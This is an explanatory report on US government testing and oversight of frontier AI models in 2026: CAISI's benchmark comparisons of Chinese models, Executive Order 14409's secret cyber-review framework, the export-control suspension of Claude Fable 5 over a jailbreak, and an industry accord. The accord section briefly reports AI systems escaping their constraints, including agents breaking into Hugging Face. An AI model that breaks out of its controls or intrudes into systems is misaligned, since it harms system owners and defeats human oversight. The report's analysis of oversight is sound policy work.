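CAISI's best-known figure is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was "about 8 months" behind the American frontier. To calculate it, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to work out from the same set of results how able each student is and how hard each question is. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

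p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). It would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

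CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro eight and a half months later, on 24 April 2026. CAISI also drew a trend line through the scores of each country's leading models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

V4 Pro's score has a small margin of error, 28 points either way. If GPT-5 had scored exactly 800, the American frontier would have risen 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points would equal about two weeks of progress.

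The choice of benchmarks matters more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. But it gave each subject equal weight, and its only test of abstract reasoning was ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had one of its weakest results. That test therefore counted as much as all the mathematics tests together.

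In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so the lag seemed to have shrunk from eight months to six. But CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the calculation and added ExploitBench, which may explain some of the decrease.

### Why other estimates are shorter

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different method for Epoch AI. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

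Their test for catching up was lenient. They recalculated the scores many times on resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. They also compared open models with closed ones from any country and averaged over five months, whereas CAISI's figure is for a single Chinese model.

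Most of the remaining difference probably comes from private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers train on public test questions or tune their models to them, which would make the longer estimate the better guide to unfamiliar work. Another is that evaluators often run open models through outside hosting services to keep private questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, but that check might not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks.

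Estimates for GLM-5.2 differ in the same way. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and put its lag at 3.4 months. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, which implies a lag of six months.

Later estimates of how far Chinese models trail vary. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3% behind on another benchmark, LiveBench, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described estimates of up to nine months, and an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. A small percentage gap can correspond to many months if the leading models are improving slowly on that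 test.

The size of the lag affects how much domestic oversight people think the United States can safely impose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. But *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China drives policy more than benchmark results do. If so, a better estimate of the lag would not settle the argument about oversight.

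### Are the comparisons fair?

The cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model CAISI picks. In 2025 it said that one American model matched the best DeepSeek model for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, so the result does not show that American frontier models were cheaper in general. According to iHLS, CAISI said it had matched models by performance, not size, which makes sense for a buyer who wants a certain quality of work at the lowest price.

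To choose a model to compare with V4 Pro, CAISI ruled out American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text that developers charge for. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek did better this time, with V4 Pro costing less on five of seven benchmarks and ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI compares the cost of completing a task with each model because token prices can mislead. V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini per token of new input, but less per token of output and about a fifth as much per token of input it had already processed. The price of already processed input matters a lot because an agent rereads its own record at every step. The comparison is limited because CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out many of the harder ones. It also used the developers'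 own prices, though other companies can host an open-weight model for more or less.

In its security tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and the Claude models with the extra filters their developers use, but ran the Chinese models without any. According to CAISI, this matches what each user would get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 doesn't get a filter with it. The results are therefore a fair guide for a company planning to host a Chinese model itself, but a weaker one for Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test and acknowledged might give different results. They also don't show how well Chinese developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The best comparison for that is between open-weight models from both countries. CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss in the 2025 tests, but NIST's announcement has no separate jailbreak figure for it.

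In the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers cannot turn these filters off, so for an attacker without special access, a weaker Chinese model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger American one that does.

The most serious objection to these tests is that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to outsell its rivals. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The department has an interest in the results, and outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks to check them.

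Several of CAISI's findings have been favourable to Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 would have scored 5% to 10% lower without it. The British institute, which has no American companies to promote, helped to test Kimi K3. CAISI's 2026 evaluations do not quote Lutnick. These facts make the scores more credible than Lutnick's summary of them. The first evaluation supports a narrower claim than his, that three DeepSeek models trailed four American ones in late 2025.

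### American models in the published record

CAISI does not appear to have published a comparable evaluation of an American model after June 2025. However, NIST's list of CAISI publications leaves out the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, so it may be missing others. The government's scores for recent American models appear mainly in its reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives a score of 57% on ExploitBench for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the model's outer filters turned off.

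This is partly because CAISI can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, whereas it often sees American models before release and under agreements with their developers. The Action Plan had also mentioned publication only for Chinese models. The June order to stop publishing assessments may have widened the difference, since CAISI still published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations the following month. Either the order did not cover Chinese models or officials made exceptions. As a result, the public can see the flaws of Chinese models more easily than those of American ones.

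The reports also cover only part of China's AI industry. They leave out unreleased models, and Alibaba, a major developer, appears only in the censorship chart for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI's mandate includes searching adversaries' systems for backdoors, but none of the main findings in the five evaluations is about one. An American company considering a Chinese model can use the evaluations to judge how capable the model is and how vulnerable it is to attack, but not whether its developer has hidden a backdoor in it.

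## How did Executive Order 14409 change the testing system?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic gave the model to selected partners so they could strengthen their cyber defences before the technology spread. Such models can find flaws in important software that people have overlooked for years, which helps both attackers and defenders.

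The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the network had no defenders. The institute later gave Kimi K3 the same kind of test, also without defenders.

Executive Order 14409 created a procedure for deciding which banks, hospitals or power companies should get an early chance to prepare. Before the order, Anthropic had chosen its partners itself. CAISI could test a model if the developer agreed, but it had announced no such procedure. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as seemingly a reaction to the cyber risks of frontier models.

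### The postponed signing

The administration was divided over how far to go. When the Commerce Department announced CAISI's three new testing agreements on 5 May, Axios described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. The announcement later disappeared from the government's website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News, reports that visitors first got an error message and were later redirected to CAISI's own site.

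The White House was also drafting an executive order. Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk* describes a draft with a voluntary 90-day review before release. Traders Union is a site for financial traders, so the figure needs some caution. Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May because, according to CBS News, he didn't want the federal government to slow down innovation. Accelerationists usually make this objection to regulation, although the review in the draft was voluntary.

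Officials kept working on the text. In a seven-page draft dated 24 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law, discuss legal authorities. The draft is secret, but Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's description of it. Trump signed the final order on 2 June, with a review period of at most 30 days. If the 90-day figure is right, the period had shrunk by two-thirds, though it isn't clear who asked for the cut.

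### What the order provides

Most of the order is about defending computer systems. It directs agencies to strengthen the government's networks and asks them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to patch first. The clearinghouse was due on 2 July. The government launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), and it has no new statutory authority.

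Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers testing. The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves much unspecified.

Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, makes the determination. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Pentagon officials. The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. Most commentators assume both.

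The order has no public definition of a covered frontier model. Biden's order set a public training compute threshold, so a company could work out from its own plans whether it had to report. Under the new order, a company can't be sure whether its model is covered until the government tells it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Clause 3(b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It has three parts:

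- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework has to include protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and against misuse by insiders.
- The developer and the government can together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure.

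The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which could come weeks before its public release, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) also points out that 30 days is the maximum length of access. Developers don't have to wait that long or hold a model back until the government finishes testing it.

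Clause 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because the clause covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Later in June, the administration used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Under section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not rely on it to challenge a designation in court, and a hospital could not rely on it to demand early access.

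### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at the start of 2027 and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 29 March.

- **11 January.** The developer asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for an answer.
- **25 January.** Officials have run the classified benchmarks and tell the developer that the model is above the threshold.
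- **30 January.** The developer opens the model to government testers. This is the earliest date within the 30-day limit.
- **February.** The testers look for dangerous cyber capabilities. The developer and the government agree on a bank and an electricity company as trusted partners.
- **1 March.** The partners get the model and use it to search their own systems for flaws.
- **29 March.** The developer releases the model to everyone.

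The government would first see the model at least 58 days before the public did, almost twice the 30 days reported in headlines. It would probably need access earlier than that, since it can't run the benchmarks without the model. The order doesn't specify whether that earlier access counts towards the 30 days.

The developer could also give the government much less time. If it released the model to partners on 1 February instead, the government would have two days. If it had no partners and released the model straight to the public, there would be no partner release from which to count the 30 days. If testers found on 26 February that the model could shut down a power grid, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release.

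The order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens. CAISI could still test it if its developer had an agreement with the centre.

### What moved

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge of section 3. They consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, among others. NIST is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult on covered models.

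| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with NIST consulted |
| Risks | Cyber, biological, chemical and other security risks | Cyber only |
| Models | Those the developer agrees to share | Those above a secret cyber threshold, if the developer agrees |
| Benchmarks | Some public, some private, some classified testing | Classified |
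| Timing | Before and after release, with no announced minimum | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Early access for outside organisations | No announced procedure | Partners chosen by the developer and the government |
| Duty to take part | None | None |

In 2024 the institute at NIST chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, and the NSA was one of the members that contributed expertise. The order reverses those roles for the most capable cyber models. This makes practical sense because the NSA employs people whose job is to break into well-defended systems, and it knows which methods foreign governments use. NIST's scientists specialize in measurement and don't have that experience.

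The order gives no reason for involving the Treasury. The department was probably included because banks are an obvious target and it already works with them on security. But it has no history of testing AI models and may lack funding for the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. It also found the division of technical work unclear, including who would develop the benchmarks.

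The change in scope matters as much as the change in leadership. The order does not cancel CAISI's agreements, so the centre can still test for biological and chemical risks, and it continued testing models after June. But the president's instructions now cover cyber in detail, with deadlines and named officials, while CAISI's work on biology still depends on the AI Action Plan, which set no deadline. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to protecting systems from outside threats.

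Three days after the order, in a related memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. He also told the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. This is the closest the administration has come to addressing the concern behind Biden's abandoned reporting rule, that foreign spies might steal a model's weights, though it again chose cooperation over compulsory reports.

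### A head start for defenders

The order makes more sense as a plan for giving defenders a head start than as a check on whether a model is safe to release. If a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws, whoever gets it first has an advantage. The order gives access to the government first, then to selected companies, and then to everyone else, and has the clearinghouse coordinate the patches.

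The head start lasts only until someone else offers a similar model without these steps. Chinese developers are not part of the framework, and if the four-month gap that CAISI found for GLM-5.2's cyber ability is typical, defenders may have only that long to fix the vulnerabilities that the newest American models can find. The head start also does little about a model that behaves dangerously after release, since the order doesn't require developers to fix it.

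### The August framework

The White House had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. It met the deadline, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 4 August officials briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Forlini's sources described the document as a "current draft", so the companies may still have been able to influence it.

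Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the administration did not intend to publish the framework. Researchers, allied governments and companies outside the process would have to guess at the rules. The official had already told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

Outsiders know about the framework's content from the order, leaks and a lawsuit. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites Politico's sources as saying that the reviews would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones. Axios' sources said that officials and companies discussed open-source models at the briefing, but gave no details. Semafor expected the framework to mirror reviews already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).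 By then, the government had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on their latest releases, and Google had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch.

The lawsuit has produced the most specific information. Protect Democracy filed its freedom of information request on 7 August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none of them. But it had to describe each record, and Bot Mutiny lists the descriptions.

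The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Seven pages is not much room for rules on access, confidentiality, intellectual property, insider threats and the choice of partners, so the framework may refer to other documents or leave much of the detail to be settled with each company.

Another 28 records are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had settled the rules for doing so. The latest is from 17 September, so the process continued after the framework was in place.

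The government justified withholding the emails by arguing that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that developers propose their customers as partners and the government approves some or all of them. If so, a large bank that already pays for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models has a good chance of early access. A rural hospital that buys from neither may never be considered, although the order names rural hospitals among the organisations that agencies should help.

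The government seems to have claimed stronger grounds for secrecy since August. The official's remark to Axios implied that at least some of the material was unclassified. In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It may have classified the document in the meantime, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. As of 6 November, the framework was still unpublished and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

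### How much has to be secret?

Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for the text. By September a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Stan argues that secrecy favours the big companies, which have read the rules, over smaller rivals and open-source developers, most of whom have not. A company that hasn't seen the framework would have to decide whether to join without knowing its terms.

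There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is critical of the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Classification also makes the tests harder to game, as with CAISI's private benchmarks. The Semafor column defending the White House argues that the reviews are mainly meant to give the government early knowledge of new capabilities. This knowledge could be valuable for the government's own hacking as well as for defence, and the column argues that the government would want to keep it private anyway.

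An agency that wants to use a new model's attack skills has a reason to learn about them early, but may have less reason to tell the public, or even software makers, about every flaw the model finds. Hickok objects to having an intelligence agency judge the models and help decide who gets them first. The order doesn't require unclassified reports to Congress or give congressional auditors a role. In June she warned that freedom of information requests would not reveal the criteria or the results. The government has so far also withheld the framework's procedural rules.

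The case for secrecy is much weaker for rules such as how long a review lasts, how a company can appeal or what qualifies a bank as a partner, because knowing them would not help anyone break into a computer. The order classifies the benchmarks in clause 3(a) but not the framework in clause 3(b). Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly accepts secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but not for the definition of a covered model. It also warns that a secret process invites suspicion of favouritism whether the government clears a model or objects to it.

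In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) agrees that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. To make the process more open, she suggests that officials could publish a rough screen based on computing power or capability and keep the detailed tests classified, so that companies would know whether to expect a review. Export-control rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret assessment methods.

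A computing threshold would be simple to apply but could miss a smaller model with strong hacking skills. It would also bring back the kind of measure Trump dropped along with Biden's order. A capability threshold would fit the order better, though it might be hard to describe publicly without revealing something about the tests.

### The proposal for outside assessors

In October Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argued that this leaves nobody outside the process able to catch a mistake. A threshold that is too high would let dangerous models through without review, while one that is too low would waste testers' time. Liu also criticised the order for giving no criteria for trusted partners, which leaves no way to judge whether an organisation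 deserves the status.

She proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do research for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

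For the second problem, Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A company that runs part of the electricity grid, for example, might qualify because of that role, even if it was not already a customer of the developer. This would also restore some of the influence NIST lost in June.

The research centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government, since the Pentagon funds several of them and would choose the assessors. They could catch technical errors, but they might be reluctant to challenge the NSA publicly, and their findings would probably remain classified. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money. If the assessment had to fit within the 30 days, a developer could release the model before the assessors had finished. The published criteria for partners would be easier to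 adopt because they would require neither a new law nor the release of any test. They would also let companies see why the government had turned them down.

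## How voluntary is government testing in practice?

Officials describe government testing of AI models as voluntary. The law is fairly clear that a developer may decline a test, and signing an agreement with CAISI probably doesn't change that. The consequences of refusing are harder to judge because there seems to be no public case of an American developer refusing a test and suffering for it. The best evidence comes from disputes between the government and Anthropic over other matters.

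### The right to refuse

CAISI has no statutory basis. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 in agreeing to testing, The Next Web wrote that the arrangement had no legal basis but was still "the closest thing America has to AI oversight". Executive Order 14409, issued a month later, added no obligation, since clause 3(c) bars using its testing provisions to create a licence requirement. No federal rule requires developers to give CAISI or the NSA their models for testing.

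Some states are stricter than the federal government. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, notes that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These laws apply even to companies that decline every federal testing request, but they don't require companies to give models to federal testers.

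If the agreements with CAISI are memoranda of understanding, a company could stop sharing new models without breaking a contract. Some terms, such as confidentiality, may still be legally binding, and anyone who sees classified results has to keep them secret. A company that leaves can't take back what the government has already learned about its models.

Joining the newer framework under Executive Order 14409 also has drawbacks. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to look closely at the terms on intellectual property and confidentiality, which were not yet settled. It warned that litigants might subpoena information about software flaws that companies share through the government's clearinghouse.

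The same lawyers doubted that the framework would stay voluntary. They argued that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect from a reasonable company. If criminals used an untested model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, the developer might struggle to explain why it had skipped a test that all its main competitors took. Ropes & Gray also expected companies that stayed out to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations. None of these predictions depends on threats from officials.

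### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over limits in their contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The dispute was still going on in February, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

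Besides ending its own purchases, the Pentagon then required defence contractors to certify that they would not use Claude, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5*, a brief account on the business site Entrepreneur Loop. Anthropic sued to reverse the blacklisting, and the case was still open in mid-June.

When a customer rejects a supplier's terms, the supplier normally loses only that contract. A certification requirement also affects the supplier's other customers. An aircraft manufacturer whose engineers wrote software with Claude, for example, would have to choose between Claude and its Pentagon work. An AI company that refuses one department could therefore lose business across a large part of American industry.

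The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not whether the government could test one, and Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI throughout. The case shows what a department will do to a company that refuses something it badly wants, but no reports say CAISI has ever wanted a test that badly. Still, a company's lawyers would probably consider the case if CAISI asked for a model the company would rather not share.

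The Anthropic dispute also shows that a company can say no to the government and survive. While the lawsuit continued, the White House worried that the government would not get enough access to Anthropic's newest model for its own use. A developer whose models the government could easily replace would be in a weaker position.

Federal purchasing gives officials a milder way to press companies. A White House order, described by Akin, already restricts which language models agencies may buy, and the White House could add CAISI testing as a condition. Companies could still refuse, but they would lose the government as a customer. A June 2026 national security memorandum set deadlines for buying and deploying AI across the military and intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, so the business at stake is growing.

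### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government has restricted models without using Executive Order 14409. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

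Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, although Commerce had not ordered it to cut off Americans. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

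The government was worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic understood to be a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and complained that the government had given no detailed written support for its position.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It apparently did so as part of an agreement with the government.

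This episode was not voluntary. Anthropic had worked with government testers since 2024, but it still received the directive, without a detailed explanation. The government's standard is also unclear. Testers had routinely got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Anthropic released that model without any restriction. Officials may well have had good reasons to treat Fable 5 differently, since a jailbreak matters more when the model is much better at hacking. But they did not publish a threshold for how capable a model, or how weak its safeguards, would have to be to bring a similar order.

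Such an order would be difficult to challenge in court. Commerce normally bases its export controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional or exceeded the act, but it couldn't simply ask a judge to decide whether the evidence justified the order.

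Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, made a similar complaint in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). She asked for clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House", which she thought were pushing other countries towards Chinese models.

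### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their constraints. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

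The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed without having announced a testing agreement.

The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee check compliance. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on dates. CNA lists these dates, citing a White House statement.

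| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and keep them from getting into computer systems unexpectedly | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "committed" |
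| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

The accord goes further than Executive Order 14409 in one respect, because its controls are supposed to catch models that misbehave without any attacker's help. But none of the four steps involves giving a model to the government. The companies will write the standards, choose the auditors and pay them. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may start work without knowing what to check. The milestones do not include publishing the audits.

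The accord has no legal force, so a company could leave without breaking a law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Semafor called it "nonbinding" in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House did not announce a penalty for missing a deadline.

A company that kept quiet about breaking its promises might run into more trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that mislead consumers. That could include a company that advertised outside audits but never held them. The accord may therefore be more enforceable than its text suggests, but only against companies that make public claims about it, and only if the FTC chooses to act.

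### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in technology. David Sacks, who held the White House's AI role before Clayton, stepped down but still advises the president, as does Jensen Huang of Nvidia, one of the companies that signed the accord.

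STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) lists three other leaders: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the agency that oversees the federal workforce. The Pentagon is therefore represented on the Force while in a lawsuit with one of the companies the Force deals with. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

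The Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Counted from the announcement, the period ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the accord's last deadlines. The Force is also supposed to look at how companies report hacks and other incidents and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. The charter calls for dealing with threats from AI while avoiding overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

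Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models before Trump announced the Force. He has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, and that the United States faces greater risks if it isn't first. He compared his task to the government's early handling of aviation, when it promoted both flying and safety, and to the SEC's job of both helping companies raise money and protecting investors.

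Both of Clayton's comparisons are to systems quite unlike the accord. An airliner needs federal certification before it can carry passengers. Listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the accord's signatories will, but federal law requires the audits and a federal overseer inspects the audit firms. Clayton knows that arrangement from the SEC. If the Force's report followed his comparisons, it would have to propose compulsory rules, which he has so far said are unnecessary.

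The Justice Department has set up its own super intelligence taskforce, which deals with the Force on its behalf. Under a memorandum of 13 October, the taskforce is to develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review. Prosecutors often consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. If the guidance treats the accord's controls as a sign of good practice, companies that never signed will have a reason to adopt them too, and the hardening that Ropes & Gray predicted would come through criminal law.

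### Do companies already need approval?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, describes a Senate bill that would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim adds in a parenthesis that the bill would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", which implies that developers already need the government's permission in practice.

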